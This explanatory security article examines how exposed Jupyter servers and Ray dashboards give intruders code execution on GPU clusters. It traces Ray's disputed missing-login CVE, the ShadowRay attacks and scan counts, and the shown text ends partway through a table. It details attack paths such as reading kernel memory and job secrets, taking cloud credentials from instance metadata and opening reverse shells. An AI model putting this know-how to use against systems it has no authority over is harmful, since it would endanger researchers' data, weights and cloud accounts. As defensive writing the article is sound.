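# Exposed Jupyter servers and Ray dashboards as entry points into GPU clusters

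## What are Jupyter servers and Ray dashboards, and why does reaching one mean running code?

A Jupyter server is a program that runs code typed into a notebook in a web browser, and it usually offers a terminal as well. Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python work over many machines, and the Ray dashboard is its web interface. Researchers use both on GPU clusters, which are groups of networked machines with graphics processors used to train or run AI models. Anyone who can send requests to either one over a network and get past any login can run programs on the machines behind it. Security researchers call this remote code execution.

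An exposed server is one that answers requests from the public internet, though it may still require a login. It is compromised only once an intruder has run code on it. Anyone can count exposed servers by scanning the internet, but confirming a compromise usually requires examining the machine itself. Defenders also learn attackers' methods from honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks. Since 2023, intruders have attacked Jupyter and Ray at scale, mostly for cryptojacking, the use of other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The same machines may also hold files of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies those files has the model.

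Ray began at the University of California, Berkeley, and the company Anyscale developed it. It moved to the PyTorch Foundation in October 2025, with more than 237 million downloads according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray*. Jupyter is a more general tool, and many people use it for teaching or statistics on machines without a GPU, so an open Jupyter server is not necessarily a way into a GPU cluster.

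### A small cluster

The *Core Concepts* page in the manual for Krayne, a tool that manages Ray clusters, has a diagram of a cluster about the size one research group might run. A head node coordinates four worker nodes. Two of the workers are ordinary machines with 15 processor cores each, and the other two have one Nvidia A100 graphics processor each. The head node serves users a notebook on port 8888 and the Ray dashboard on port 8265.

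Ray's *Key Concepts* describes the head node as the same as a worker node, except that it also runs the processes that manage the cluster. One of these is the autoscaler, which tries to add workers when the workload needs more resources than the cluster has, and removes idle workers.

The machines also need shared file storage. Ray's guide to AWS, Amazon's cloud, covers both a shared file system that every node can open and S3, Amazon's storage service. The group keeps its datasets and checkpoints there. Checkpoints are copies of the model weights that a training run saves at intervals so that it can resume after a crash. The group rents and pays for the machines through a cloud account.

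A researcher might spend the morning in a notebook, looking at data and trying an idea on a small sample. When the idea works, the researcher submits the full training run to Ray, closes the laptop, and checks the run's progress on the dashboard later.

### The path of a notebook cell

A notebook consists of cells, short blocks of code or text that the user can run one at a time. When the researcher opens a notebook, the browser requests a session from the Jupyter server and sends the notebook's name, its path and the kind of kernel the notebook needs. A kernel is a separate process that does the computing. The server launches the kernel, gives it an identifier, records the session and returns the details to the browser, according to Jupyter's *Architecture Diagrams*.

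The researcher now types a line into a cell and runs it. The browser sends the text to the Jupyter server over a two-way connection that stays open. The server passes the text to the kernel as a structured message, the kernel executes it, and the output returns by the same route and appears under the cell. Jupyter's *Architecture* page explains that the browser, the kernel and the notebook file on disk have no direct links, so everything between them goes through the server, which also saves the file.

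The kernel receives only the text of a cell, not the rest of the notebook, so an intruder can run code from any program that can send the right messages, without a notebook or a browser. Several clients can attach to one kernel at the same time and share its variables. An intruder who joins a running kernel could therefore read whatever its owner has loaded into memory, such as a dataset or a model. The kernel can also run on a different machine from the server, through a component called a gateway, so access to a notebook server on a modest machine may let an intruder run code on a GPU node.

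The terminal is even more direct, because it gives the browser a command line on the server's machine without going through Python. Jupyter's security documentation sorts requests into "read", "write" and "execute", and puts kernels and terminals under "execute". It advises treating that permission as roughly equivalent to all the others, since a person who can run code can use it to read and change files. The distinction has little practical effect on a standard installation, because Jupyter leaves these finer permissions off by default and lets every logged-in user do everything.

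### The path of a Ray job

Ray receives most of its work through the Jobs API, a web interface that programs use to send a Ray cluster commands to run. The API shares an address and a port with the dashboard. According to Ray's overview of jobs, a submission consists of a command and a description of the files and software packages it needs. Ray comes with a command-line tool and a Python library for submitting jobs, both of which send ordinary web requests to a job server on the head node. Any other software that can send web requests can also submit a job, from inside or outside the cluster.

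Ray handles the rest automatically. The job server starts the command on the head node, unless the submission reserves processors or memory for it, in which case it may run elsewhere. Ray copies the submitted working directory to every node and installs the listed packages across the workers. The command is usually a Python script, but Ray will run other shell commands too. The process that runs the script, called the driver, splits the heavy work into tasks and actors. Tasks are functions that can run on other machines, and actors are longer-lived workers that keep data between calls. The script can specify how many processors or GPUs each one needs, and the scheduler uses those requests to decide where to place it, as the programmers' version of Ray's *Key Concepts* explains. Printed output streams back to whoever submitted the job, and the job keeps running if that person disconnects.

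So one request to one port on one machine can start work on every machine in the cluster. The autoscaler sizes the cluster by the resources that tasks and actors request, not by how busy the machines are. An intruder's job that requested many GPUs could therefore, in principle, add rented GPUs to the cluster at the owner's expense, up to whatever limit the owner had set.

### Running code is what the tools are for

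Most attacks on web services begin with a mistake in the software. An online shop, for example, takes in search terms, quantities and delivery addresses, and the shop's code determines what happens to them. Visitors have no legitimate way to run a command on the shop's machine, so an attacker must find a flaw, such as a form field whose contents end up in a system command. The programmers can stop the attack by repairing the flaw.

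Jupyter and Ray are designed to run the code a visitor submits, so the visitor doesn't need to find a flaw that allows it. "The whole point of Jupyter is arbitrary code execution," its developers write in Jupyter's security documentation, adding that they don't want to limit what a notebook can do. They use a narrower definition of a security problem, which is code running merely because someone has opened a notebook that another person wrote. Jupyter has elaborate rules to prevent that, but once a user chooses to run a cell, it treats the code as trusted.

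Ray's *Security* page warns that anybody who can access the ports of the dashboard, the Jobs API or Ray Client (a tool for working interactively with a distant cluster) can execute arbitrary code. They can do this by submitting a job, or by exploiting the format in which Ray moves Python objects between machines, since unpacking an object in that format can itself run code. The same page says that Ray "doesn't differentiate between a tuning experiment, a rootkit install, or an S3 bucket inspection" (a rootkit is software that hides an intruder's presence). It is hard to see how it could, since a training script and a cryptocurrency miner both occupy the GPUs for days and communicate with other machines.

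Saglam (2026) likewise writes in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, a post on Anyscale's blog, that the dashboard and the Jobs API "deliberately execute code that is submitted to them." Both tools have also had bugs, including the one the post is about, but an intruder who can reach a server that has no login check can run code without exploiting a bug.

Organisations usually manage security by installing updates and scanning their machines for entries in the CVE catalogue, the public list of software vulnerabilities. But a fully updated Jupyter server with its login switched off is as open as an old one. Ray's lack of a login received a CVE entry in 2023, but Anyscale objected that the behaviour was intended, and the entry is labelled "disputed", which means that its status as a vulnerability is contested. Intruders used Ray's open Jobs API in the campaign that Oligo Security named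 ShadowRay.

### Ports, addresses and logins

Whether a stranger can reach one of these servers depends first on where it listens. A machine on a network has one or more addresses, and each address has thousands of numbered ports, which let the machine direct an incoming connection to the right program. Jupyter normally uses port 8888 and the Ray dashboard port 8265. These numbers are public, so anyone scanning for either tool can try the same port on millions of addresses.

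When a program opens a port, it also chooses the addresses on which it will accept connections. A server that listens only on 127.0.0.1, also known as localhost or the loopback address, accepts connections from programs on the same machine, and other computers cannot connect to it directly. A server that listens on 0.0.0.0 accepts connections through every network interface on the machine, including wired, wireless and private network connections. Ray's dashboard listens on 127.0.0.1 by default. A Docker container is an isolated environment with its own loopback address, so that default would make a dashboard inside the container unreachable even from the host machine. Ray's dashboard guide therefore tells Docker users to set the address themselves and gives 0.0.0.0 as an example.

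A server that listens on all interfaces may still be unreachable from the internet, because the machine has no public address or a firewall blocks outside connections. But Saglam points out that a dashboard with this setting on a developer's laptop is reachable from anything else on the home or office network.

Researchers can forward the dashboard's port over SSH, the encrypted protocol administrators use to log in to remote machines, and work remotely without opening the port. The SSH connection links a port on the researcher's laptop to the dashboard's port on the head node. The browser connects to 127.0.0.1 on the laptop, and the dashboard receives the connection as though it came from the head node itself. A stranger would need an SSH login to use the same route. Ray's guide to configuring the dashboard recommends port forwarding for clusters started by hand.

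Jupyter keeps strangers out chiefly with a login. When the owner launches the server, it generates a token and prints it in the terminal. The token is a long secret string that a client sends with each request to show that it is allowed in. The owner can use a password instead, or can switch off both, which the developers advise against unless some other layer controls access. Ray has relied on running inside a network that strangers cannot enter. It had no built-in login until November 2025, when it added a token check. The check was optional at first, though Ray's guide to tokens describes a move towards having it on by default.

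A token protects a server only while it stays secret, and a single line of configuration can remove it. With a network boundary, every host and service inside is, in Saglam's words, "in effect, authorized to submit work to the cluster". That would include a compromised printer or a colleague's infected laptop. Boundaries also tend to restrict incoming connections more than outgoing ones. An intruder who can run one command can exploit this by opening a reverse shell, a connection from the compromised machine out to the intruder, who can then type further commands on it.

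### Inherited identity

The damage a submitted command can do depends on the user account it runs under. A process that starts another normally passes on its account and its environment variables, the named settings that programs read when they start. The Jupyter server starts the kernel behind a notebook, and Ray starts the command in a Ray job. In both cases, access doesn't depend on who sent the code, so a stranger's code gets the same access as the owner's. CCP-EM's *Security in Doppio* describes the same risk in Doppio, an electron microscopy program whose login borrows from Jupyter's, which can run arbitrary code "with the permissions of the user who launched the server".

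If a researcher can open the training data and checkpoints, so can code that arrives through the researcher's Jupyter server. Permissions on shared storage are sometimes looser than they need to be. For example, the sample setup for a shared file system in Ray's AWS guide opens the mounted directory to every account on the machine. Some servers also run as root, the administrator account that can read and change nearly everything on a Linux machine. Oligo Security reports in *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* that many of the clusters it examined ran as root. A container can restrict code to the container's own files, but a container that trains a model needs access to the data and checkpoints.

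An intruder would next look at environment variables. Researchers often put passwords and access keys there so that a script can log in to a database or download a private model. Ray's dashboard guide calls this a common pattern and lists cloud keys, database passwords and API tokens (keys to online services) among the usual contents. Current versions of the dashboard hide the values from web browsers, but Ray's command-line tools and Python library still return them in plain text. Anyone who can query the cluster may therefore be able to read the secrets of other people's jobs without running any code. Ray does not try to isolate the jobs on a cluster from one another, and its developers advise using separate clusters for work that must stay apart.

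An intruder gets the widest reach through the cloud account. A rented machine can have a role, a set of permissions that the cloud provider attaches to the machine so that programs on it need no stored password. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* describes how a program gets temporary credentials from a local service, the instance metadata service, and then acts with the role's permissions. An intruder's program on the machine can do the same. Datadog Security Labs' *Stealing EC2 instance credentials through the Instance Metadata Service* warns that an attacker with access to the machine can also take the credentials and use them elsewhere.

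According to Ray's guide to AWS, the nodes of a Ray cluster have full permissions by default over EC2, which rents out machines, and S3, which stores files. The guide calls this a good default for trying Ray out and suggests that users may want to reduce the permissions. It also includes a fix for workers that cannot find any credentials, so the role that grants these permissions is probably not on every machine. The head node is more likely to have it, and submitted commands run there unless the submission specifies otherwise. With the default role, one job could list and copy files from storage unrelated to the cluster, or start new machines at the owner's expense. If the owner has switched to a role that can only read one storage bucket, the same job can still copy the contents of that bucket and whatever is on the nodes.

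## Why did Ray ship without a login when Jupyter asks for a token?

Both tools began without a login, but Jupyter's developers made one the default in December 2016. Ray had no login of its own until November 2025, and a Ray cluster of several machines can still start without one. Both groups of developers understood the danger, since both wrote in their documentation that anyone who can reach the tool can run code with it. Ray's developers relied on the network around the tool to keep strangers out, while Jupyter's developers decided that the tool itself should do so.

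### Jupyter's token

Jupyter's notebook server grew out of the IPython Notebook, which people mostly ran for themselves. According to *Cross Origin Websocket Hijacking of IPython*, most users started it on 127.0.0.1 with the default port and no authentication, reasoning that nothing on the web could reach it there. But the browser runs on the same machine, so a website open in one tab could try to connect to the notebook server. On a shared university machine, other users could also connect, because every account can reach 127.0.0.1.

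Jupyter's developers added the token in version 4.3, and the release notes describe it as the biggest change for users. Jupyter's *Security release* (2016) announced versions 4.3.0 and 4.3.1 together that December. Jupyter's security documentation explains that it is important to restrict access to the server because anyone with access can run arbitrary code. Version 4.3.1 also fixed a flaw in every earlier release that let a malicious web form start kernels in some browsers, although the form could not run code in those kernels.

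Most Jupyter users never have to type the token. The server prints a link in the terminal with the token at the end, and normally also opens the user's browser with a second, single-use token. The browser sends this second token with its first request. The server then discards it and gives the browser a cookie, which the browser sends with later requests to show that it has already logged in. If the server is on a remote machine and can't open a browser, the user copies the link from the terminal.

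The link works as a login because a stranger on the network can't read the owner's terminal. But other people logged in to the same machine could briefly see the token in the command that launched the browser, and could use it before the owner did. Jupyter's developers fixed this in version 5.7.3 by passing the token to the browser in a file.

Jupyter's new default did break things. Necromuralist (2016), in *How Do You Disable Authentication*, reported that the token had stopped an add-on for the text editor Emacs from opening notebooks, and asked how to switch the token off. One Jupyter developer pointed to the setting, and another, Thomas Kluyver, warned that "if you disable it, you reopen the hole it closes." The add-on's developer offered a workaround within four days. The thread has since had more than 5,000 views, so the question was probably not rare.

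Jupyter's developers kept the default anyway, and the current Jupyter Server still generates a token unless the owner sets a password. They also considered adding further checks. In *More on DNS rebinding*, a developer signing as Thomas favoured one because browsers are complex and Jupyter is designed to execute arbitrary code. Security engineers call this defence in depth, meaning that an intruder who gets past one layer of protection still has to defeat the next.

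### Ray's rule

Ray's developers write in their security documentation that "security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster." They say platform providers, who supply the machines, must keep the cluster on a controlled network and give their colleagues a safe way to reach the dashboard. Programmers who use Ray must run only code they trust and decide which projects need separate clusters.

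The rule suits Ray's design. The nodes constantly exchange data, status signals and logs, so it makes sense to treat the cluster as one large computer whose parts trust each other and to protect it at the network boundary. A large company may have a platform team that knows how to run a private network, but a doctoral student who rents four machines is both the programmer and the platform provider. The rule protects the student's cluster only if the student has read it and knows how to follow it.

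### Five reports in 2023

Three parties reported security problems in Ray during 2023: the security-testing company Bishop Fox, the researcher Sierra Haex, and Protect AI, a company that collects reports from independent researchers through the site huntr. The reports led to five CVE entries, and Anyscale, Ray's developer, replied to all of them in one blog post, *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023).

Bishop Fox (2023) notified Anyscale of three problems on 28 August. One was that the dashboard fetched any web address a visitor gave it. Bishop Fox's testers used this to make the head node request its own cloud credentials and return them. They then used the credentials to alter another rented machine so that it opened a root reverse shell to them the next time it started. A researcher had already reported the same flaw to Protect AI in July 2022.

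Another problem was that the dashboard's log viewer would return any file the dashboard's account could read, including the SSH key that Ray uses to log in to the other nodes.

Bishop Fox's remaining report, on the missing login, became CVE-2023-48022. Attackers had little need for the other two flaws because the Jobs API was open. Bishop Fox noted that Ray's documentation described an optional mode in which both ends of a connection prove their identity with certificates. But an administrator who turned it on still could not give one person full access and another read-only access.

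Not all security researchers treated the missing login as a vulnerability. Bryce Bearchell reported it twice through huntr in the same period, and both reports were closed because Anyscale considered the behaviour intended. Protect AI published a ready-made attack module that used the open Jobs API, but according to Bishop Fox it did not list the missing login as a flaw.

Anyscale fixed the other four problems, releasing the last fixes in Ray 2.8.1 on 1 December 2023. It did not change the fifth, the lack of a login, which in its opinion was neither a vulnerability nor a bug. MITRE's official catalogue record, *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), is therefore tagged "disputed", which means that the people who run the catalogue take no side. The record also notes the vendor's position that Ray is not meant for use outside a strictly controlled network.

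CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, later added a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 to the same record. The score is high because an attacker can work over the network without an account or any action by a user. Some of CISA's other additions are less reliable. CISA classified the missing login as the address-fetching flaw, perhaps because Bishop Fox had at first swapped the two CVE numbers and did not correct them until 4 December. CISA's assessment of 29 March 2024 also put exploitation at the "proof of concept" stage, although Oligo Security had described real attacks earlier that week.

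### How a disputed entry drops out of sight

Many CVE scanners list a project's software packages and their versions, look each one up in a vulnerability database, and report the matches, without examining a running system. If the database omits an entry, or the scanner filters out disputed entries, the security team gets no alert.

Oligo Security found in March 2024 that Google's open-source vulnerability database, OSV, did not list CVE-2023-48022, and that many scanners ignored disputed entries, including this one. Oligo calls it a "shadow vulnerability", meaning one that attackers can use but such scans don't show.

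The databases have since added the vulnerability, but slowly. Red Hat's bug tracker entry, *CVE-2023-48022 ray* (2025), dates from 7 August 2025, about 20 months after the CVE entry appeared. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) now lists the vulnerability as disputed, and the flaw's identifier in the Python community's advisory database has a 2026 number. The dispute may have caused these delays, though none of the entries gives a reason.

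Scanners would have had trouble with this entry even if it hadn't been disputed. OSV lists only two affected versions, 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, the two in Bishop Fox's advisory. Every later version up to 2.51 also lacked a built-in login, but a scanner that relied on this list alone would flag none of them. A broader list would flag every old copy of Ray, including those on well-isolated networks, because a version number doesn't show who can reach the dashboard.

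Oligo concludes that defenders have to monitor systems while they run, and it sells security tools that do this. Its diagnosis is sound, but anyone can also do a simpler check by trying to open the dashboard's port from outside the network. The result doesn't depend on what the CVE catalogue contains.

### Anyscale's arguments

Anyscale argued mainly that Ray is meant to run code, and it applied this argument even to bugs it had fixed. One bug let a malformed web request run commands through the dashboard. But anyone who can send the dashboard a request can already submit those commands as a job, so the bug gives them no new ability.

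The argument that Ray needs no login because it exists to run submitted code is correct as long as everyone who can reach the dashboard is entitled to use it. Running submitted code is not a flaw in Ray, but that leaves open who should be able to submit it. SSH also exists to run commands on other machines, and few people would think it should drop its login for that reason. Jupyter's developers started from the same premise, that their tool exists to run arbitrary code, and added a login because of it.

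The argument about false assurance is stronger. Anyscale wrote that it had seriously considered adding authentication, but feared that users would trust it too much and have only a "facade of security". Bishop Fox's findings give this some support. Its testers could also run code without a login through Ray Client, which has its own port, and Bearchell had found another open interface on a third port. A password on the dashboard alone would have left both of these interfaces open, and owners might well have thought that the cluster was secure.

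The fear that a login would lead people to neglect their networks counts more against a half-finished login than against a complete one. Anyscale also did not test whether this neglect would leave people worse off overall. The compromised clusters that Oligo found had neither a login nor an effective barrier around them. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) acknowledges that Anyscale used authentication in its own commercial service. In the 2023 post, Anyscale conceded much of the point, accepting that "reasonable minds can differ" and promising a login in a future release as an additional layer.

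The third argument, that a login would break existing deployments, comes from Oligo Security's account of Anyscale's thinking. Anyscale's own post does not mention it. The instructions that Ray's developers have now written for adding a login suggest that the difficulty is real. Every node and client needs the same token, as does any program that collects performance data from the cluster, unless the owner exempts that data. A node without the token cannot join, and Ray never falls back to an open connection when the settings on two machines differ.

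Jupyter's change caused much less trouble because the typical user ran one server and one browser on the same machine. But an optional login would have broken nothing in either tool, so the risk of breakage is a good reason to leave a new login off by default at first, but not to omit it entirely.

### The critics' arguments

Critics reply that a rule in the documentation protects only the people who read and follow it. Oligo discussed Ray with industry experts who had not heard of the Jobs API or the CVE entry, but this is an anecdote because Oligo doesn't say how many experts it asked or how it chose them. The exposed clusters are better evidence. *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack* reports that Oligo told TechTarget it had observed around 500 exposed addresses. Each one belonged to someone who had not kept the cluster on an isolated network.

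Anyscale responded that, to its knowledge, none of its customers had reported malicious activity related to the missing login. That is weak evidence about users of the free version, which the dispute was about, because Anyscale manages authentication for its paying customers. The same week, the company released a tool for checking whether a cluster had been exposed by accident, which suggests it didn't think the written warning was enough.

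Critics also object to Ray's deployment templates, the ready-made configuration files that people copy to get a cluster running. According to Oligo Security, many templates on GitHub set the dashboard to listen on all network interfaces and forward its port. Oligo also criticises Ray's own guide for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, for encouraging readers to expose the dashboard this way.

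A dashboard inside a container usually has to listen on more than the loopback address, so the setting is less damning than it sounds. Strangers can reach the dashboard only if the surrounding network also lets them in, and Oligo itself writes that the templates are "possibly exposing" the machine. But the templates do remove the loopback default, one of Ray's two protections, and leave only the network to keep strangers out. Some users were following the documentation, so it is hard to blame users in general for ignoring it.

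The critics have the better case on whether Ray should have had a login. Anyscale was right that a login can't replace isolation, but few people had proposed using one that way. Bishop Fox had advised users to put their clusters on isolated networks, and to add a login in front of the dashboard if people outside the network needed access.

### The token reaches Ray

Ray added token authentication in version 2.52.0, released on 21 November 2025 according to piwheels' release list, *ray*. Saglam announced it on Anyscale's blog the same day and called the lack of authentication a missing layer in Ray's security. He wrote that relying on network access was sufficient for trusted environments but not ideal for shared or cloud-hosted ones. The token covers the dashboard, the Jobs API, Ray Client and the traffic between nodes, so it is more complete than the authentication Anyscale had worried about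 in 2023.

Owners had to turn the feature on, although the announcement described it as "opt-out", which would mean it was on by default. Upgrading a cluster to 2.52.0 without changing any settings left it as open as before.

The security company VulnCheck issued a new CVE entry for this, CVE-2025-34351, within a week. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* credits the researcher Jonathan Leitschuh and gives the problem a severity of 9.3. The entry appeared on 27 November, and VulnCheck withdrew it on 2 December, according to OpenCVE's dated history (2025).

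VulnCheck withdrew the entry at the request of MITRE, which oversees this part of the catalogue. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) reproduces the official reason, which is that the entry "did not identify a valid vulnerability based on the vendor's product security model" under the CVE programme's dispute policy. A week later, VulnCheck added a second reason, that the entry conflicted with CVE-2023-48022.

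The second reason is easy to accept, because both entries describe strangers submitting jobs to a cluster without authentication, and one problem should not have two numbers. The first reason is harder to reconcile with the older entry, CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale had used the same security model to contest it, yet MITRE kept it in the catalogue as disputed and added a note that users of version 2.52.0 and later can turn on token authentication. If the vendor's model determines what counts as a vulnerability, a vendor can keep a dangerous default out of the catalogue by documenting it as intended. On the other hand, the catalogue would be much less useful if it listed every tool that is unsafe when installed in the wrong place.

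The default did not change for most of the following year. In August 2026 Saglam wrote that the token was still "opt-in" and that Anyscale was working to make it the default. Saglam was responding to a US government warning about CVE-2025-62593, a separate flaw that let web pages reach Ray on a developer's laptop.

The change has now begun. According to the download statistics on pepy.tech's *ray*, the latest release is 2.59.0, from 2 October 2026. Ray's guide to that release and Ray's guide to the version under development describe a default that arrives in two steps:

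| Ray version | Cluster that a Python script starts on its own machine | Head node that someone starts from the command line |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2.52 | No token available | No token available |
| 2.52 until 2.59 | Off unless the owner turns it on | Off unless the owner turns it on |
| 2.59 | On, and Ray creates the token | On if the machine already has a token; otherwise the cluster starts open, with a warning |
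| 2.61 (planned) | On, and Ray creates the token | On, and Ray refuses to start without a token |

The first step mainly protects people who run Ray on one machine, such as a laptop. A GPU cluster usually has a head node and separate workers, and in 2.59 its owner can still start it with no login and see only a line in a log. If the owner does have a token, the head node uses it automatically, but the workers don't use it and cannot join until someone changes a setting on each of them. Some owners will probably solve this by turning the token off.

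A new default also applies only to people who upgrade. According to pepy.tech, the two most downloaded versions over the last quarter were 2.56.1 (14% of downloads) and 2.55.1 (about 10%). Both leave the token off. Many of these downloads come from automated build systems, so the shares don't directly measure how many clusters run each version, but they suggest that clusters without a login will be common well into 2027.

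### Why research tools tend to have weak logins

The two histories suggest some general causes, though the developers have confirmed only parts of them. One is that research tools often begin with a single user. This is well documented for Jupyter, which most people ran on their own computers, where they saw no need for a login. Ray was designed for clusters, but its guide similarly assumes that a machine used for local work has one user or that its owner trusts everyone on it. It is plausible that Ray's developers extended this trust from a personal computer to a research group's cluster, and that nobody revisited it when companies began to run Ray on rented machines. Saglam's remark about trusted and shared environments is consistent with this account but doesn't confirm it.

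Ease of first use matters too, because a researcher trying a new tool wants a result within minutes and a login is one more thing that can fail. Jupyter's developers stress in their release notes that users shouldn't have to enter anything, and Ray likewise saves its first default token to a file without the user's help. Ray's developers first turned the login on for clusters that a script starts on its own machine, where the software can deliver the token automatically. Jupyter's developers turned it on all at once for every server without a password, including remote ones, whose users had to copy the link by hand.

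Delivering the token is much harder when most of the traffic is between machines, because no person is there to paste it in. *Token Authentication*, a design document for Ray's programmers, explains that Ray has parts in two programming languages and uses two protocols, and that each kind of connection has to attach the token and check it. Web services don't check it automatically, so a programmer who adds a new one and forgets the check leaves it open. This work probably explains much of the delay between Anyscale's promise in November 2023 and the release two years later. It doesn't explain why Ray had no simpler check in the meantime, since owners could already put a proxy with a login in front of the dashboard, as Bishop Fox had advised.

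The last cause is economic, and it is mostly inference. Anyscale would have had to build the login and answer complaints about clusters it broke, while whoever rented an open cluster bore the losses when an intruder took it over. Anyscale's own customers already had authentication, which made the problem less urgent for the company. There is no evidence that Anyscale kept a login out of the free version to sell its service, and its 2023 promise to add one counts against that motive.

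Other companies now do some of the security work that Ray leaves to platform providers. Red Hat's *Implementing best practices* describes a version of its OpenShift AI platform that sets up network isolation and authentication for Ray clusters by default. A group that rents its own machines and installs Ray by hand has to set these up itself.

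## How do private servers end up on the internet, and how many have?

An unmodified Jupyter notebook server accepts connections only from its own machine, as *Jupyter as Common Technology Platform for Interactive HPC Services* (2018) points out, and so does the Ray dashboard. A stranger can get in only if someone makes the server listen on an outside address and the network lets the connection through. With Jupyter, someone must also have removed or leaked the token. Ray had no token until late 2025, so the first two conditions were enough.

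People often make these changes because the secure methods are inconvenient. *The SDSC Satellite Reverse Proxy Service for Launching Secure Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) reports that established protections, such as an SSH tunnel, put users off even when they work well. The San Diego Supercomputer Center, which regards a notebook as a back door into its owner's account, built the service to let users open one securely by pasting a link.

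### The routes

The first setting to change is usually the listening address. When a colleague can't connect to the dashboard, someone sets the address to 0.0.0.0. This lets the colleague connect, but on a rented machine with a public address it can also open the dashboard to the whole internet. *ShadowRay 2.0*, by Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) of Oligo Security, recommends choosing one specific address instead, such as the machine's address on a private network.

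If the program runs in a container, the user also has to publish its port, which means telling Docker to forward a port on the host machine to the one in the container. Docker publishes the port on all of the host's addresses unless the user specifies one, although most people think of publishing as a link between the container and their own computer. On Linux, Docker also writes its own forwarding rules, which take effect before those of ufw, a common firewall tool, so the owner may believe that ufw is blocking a port that is open.

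A cloud provider's firewall normally blocks incoming connections to a machine until the owner adds a rule listing ports and the addresses that may connect to them. Home and mobile addresses change from time to time, so a rule written for one person stops working, and the easiest permanent fix is to allow every address. Aqua Security's *Threat Actors Hijack Misconfigured Servers for Live Sports Streaming* lists missing firewalls among the main ways Jupyter servers become vulnerable.

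A few lines of configuration can also expose a server running in a Kubernetes cluster. Kubernetes gives a group of containers a stable address through an object called a service, which by default only other programs in the cluster can reach. Changing the service's type to "load balancer" usually makes the cloud provider assign it a public address. Adding an ingress, which routes web traffic into the cluster by host name, can also make the service public. An engineer who publishes the Ray dashboard so that the team can watch its jobs may not know that the same port accepts new jobs, because the dashboard looks like a status page.

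All of this leaves Jupyter's token in place, but an owner can switch off authentication by setting an empty password, as Karl, Musch and colleagues (2022) explain in *No Keys to the Kingdom Required*. They found many reports from users who could no longer open their notebooks after Jupyter introduced its default login in December 2016. A Stack Overflow question about this had more than 80,000 views, and the accepted answer gave instructions for removing the password, with a warning that this was "very unsafe". Most of the open notebooks in their scan ran releases from shortly after the change, and because those releases require a login by default, somebody had turned it off.

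Token authentication can also fail while it is enabled, because the login link contains the token and anyone who pastes the link into a group chat or a bug report shares the token too. Aqua Security lists such token mishandling as a separate cause of exposure.

### How one server opens

Suppose a doctoral student rents a GPU machine and runs Jupyter and Ray in a container because it comes with the right GPU software. To open Jupyter and the Ray dashboard in a browser, the student has to set both programs to listen on all interfaces and publish ports 8888 and 8265. The cloud firewall allows only SSH, so the student connects through an SSH tunnel and nobody else can reach either program.

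The container restarts after every crash, and Jupyter generates a new token each time. The student gets tired of copying the token and sets it to an empty string. This is sensible because anyone who reaches the notebook has already logged in over SSH.

Two months later, the student's supervisor wants to follow a training run but has never used SSH. The student adds a firewall rule that lets the supervisor's office IP address connect to ports 8000 to 8999, which covers both tools. When the supervisor leaves for a conference, the page stops loading. The student widens the rule to all addresses, intending to change it back the following week.

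Anyone who finds port 8888 can now open a terminal, and anyone who finds port 8265 can submit jobs. No program has displayed an error, because each is running as the student configured it. The student blanked the token while the firewall was closed and had forgotten doing so by the time the firewall opened.

Someone with security training might have noticed the exposure, but many researchers have no such training. Assaf Morag, an analyst at Aqua Security who trained as a data scientist, said in Dark Reading's *Data Scientists, Watch Out* that the training had not focused on data security.

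### What the guides recommend

In 2024, Oligo Security complained about deployment templates, Ray's Kubernetes guide, and KubeRay, the software that runs Ray on Kubernetes. The advice for containers has not changed much, and Ray's dashboard guide still gives 0.0.0.0 as its example for Docker.

Other AI tools follow the same pattern. *InferD* (2026) gives the example of Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine. Ollama listens on the loopback address by default, but the documented multi-user setup makes it listen on all interfaces. *InferD* argues that exposure is a predictable result of shipping software this way, not simply carelessness. Similarly, the scanning company LeakIX says in *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) that people copy insecure examples "because that's how you follow a tutorial".

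The scan by Karl and colleagues offers some evidence that default settings are to blame. Docker's control interface and the cluster managers Hadoop and Nomad all lacked a login by default, and between 59% and 74% of the exposed servers running them were open. For Jupyter, the share was between 3% and 4%. Zeppelin was an exception, because it is a notebook tool that also lacked a default login, yet only 8% of its exposed servers were open. Karl and colleagues did not test Ray, but it resembles the cluster managers much more than it resembles Jupyter.

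### How a scan recognises a server

Karl and colleagues ran their scan on 3 June 2021, using 64 rented machines for about 22 hours. It covered about 3.5 billion addresses, nearly all of those in IPv4, the older and still dominant addressing system.

The scanner tried 12 ports on each address and noted which were open. It then requested a web page from each open port and searched the text for signatures, which are phrases or file names typical of one application. If the page matched, the scanner requested another page or function that should require a login and checked whether the server returned it. It sent only requests that read information, so it never ran code on anyone's machine.

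An open port is weak evidence of a Jupyter server. Port 8888 was open on 2.4 million addresses, but the scan identified fewer than 11,000 Jupyter servers across all 12 ports.

Many published counts include every server that matches a signature, without checking whether it is open. They come from Shodan, Censys or FOFA, search engines that continually scan internet-connected machines and store the results. A user who searches for a phrase or a port gets the number of matching records. A search for "Jupyter Notebook" can match login pages as well as open notebooks. Software versions are also a poor guide to whether a server is vulnerable. LeakIX notes that a repaired server that still reports an old version gets flagged, while a vulnerable one with a customised greeting gets missed.

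Confirming that a server requires no login doesn't show that anyone has broken in. A scanner receives only the page that the server returns, and a miner running in the background may not change that page. Ray's dashboard is a partial exception because its job history may include an intruder's commands.

### Open Jupyter servers

The best surveys of Jupyter count reachable servers and open servers separately. Aqua Security has published two such counts, the first in *Real-world Cyber Attacks Targeting Data Science Tools*. More recently, Hou, Han and colleagues used FOFA to search for 15 tools that people use with language models (*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, 2025).

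| Date | Source | Servers found | Open without a login |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Karl and colleagues, own scan | 9,549 Jupyter Notebook | 313 (3.3%) |
| June 2021 | Karl and colleagues, own scan | 1,369 JupyterLab, the newer interface | 53 (3.9%) |
| April 2022 | Aqua Security, using Shodan | 10,000 Jupyter Notebook | 70 (0.7%) |
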